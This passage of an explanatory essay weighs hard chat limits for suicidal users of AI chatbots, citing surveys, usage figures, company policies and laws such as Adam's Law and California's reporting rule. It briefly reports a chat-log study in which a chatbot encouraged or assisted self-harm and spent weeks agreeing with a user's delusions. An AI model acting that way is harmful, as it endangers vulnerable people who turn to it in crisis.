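A hard limit could leave a suicidal person alone during a crisis. At three in the morning, they may have nobody else to talk to, and talking can help. Moore and colleagues' chat-log study cites research in which discussing suicidal thoughts benefited patients. In a survey published in 2024, 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group and relied on the students' own judgments of their past, but even a few true cases would matter. Police negotiators also try to keep a person in crisis talking.

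Any limit that applies to everyone will eventually affect people at risk of suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Supporters of limits can reply that the conversation may be dangerous. The chatbot encouraged or assisted self-harm after roughly one in ten suicidal messages in the chat logs, and one of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging it. A chatbot that has spent weeks agreeing with someone's delusions is also a poor substitute for a trained negotiator with colleagues listening.

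But this reply supports replacing the chatbot rather than leaving the person with nothing. Anthropic told its models not to end a chat if the user might be at immediate risk of harming themselves or others. China's draft would require a human to take over when a user clearly says they intend to commit suicide. When companies find a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child, Adam's Law requires them to alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Notifying a parent could help many children, but it could endanger a child whose distress comes from violence at home.

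The simplest solution would be to exempt people in crisis from the time limit, but a determined user could easily use the exemption to keep an unsafe chat going. A better design might close the ordinary chat and open a restricted one, with a model that performs well on long transcripts, a short safety note instead of the full history, and a button that connects the user to a person. Nobody appears to have tested this combination either.

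From July 2027, California requires companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services. As with the surgical checklists that hospitals recorded as complete, a large number of referrals wouldn't show that anyone had received help. Companies and crisis lines would have to find out how many people reached a counsellor, and how many closed the referral message and opened another chatbot.
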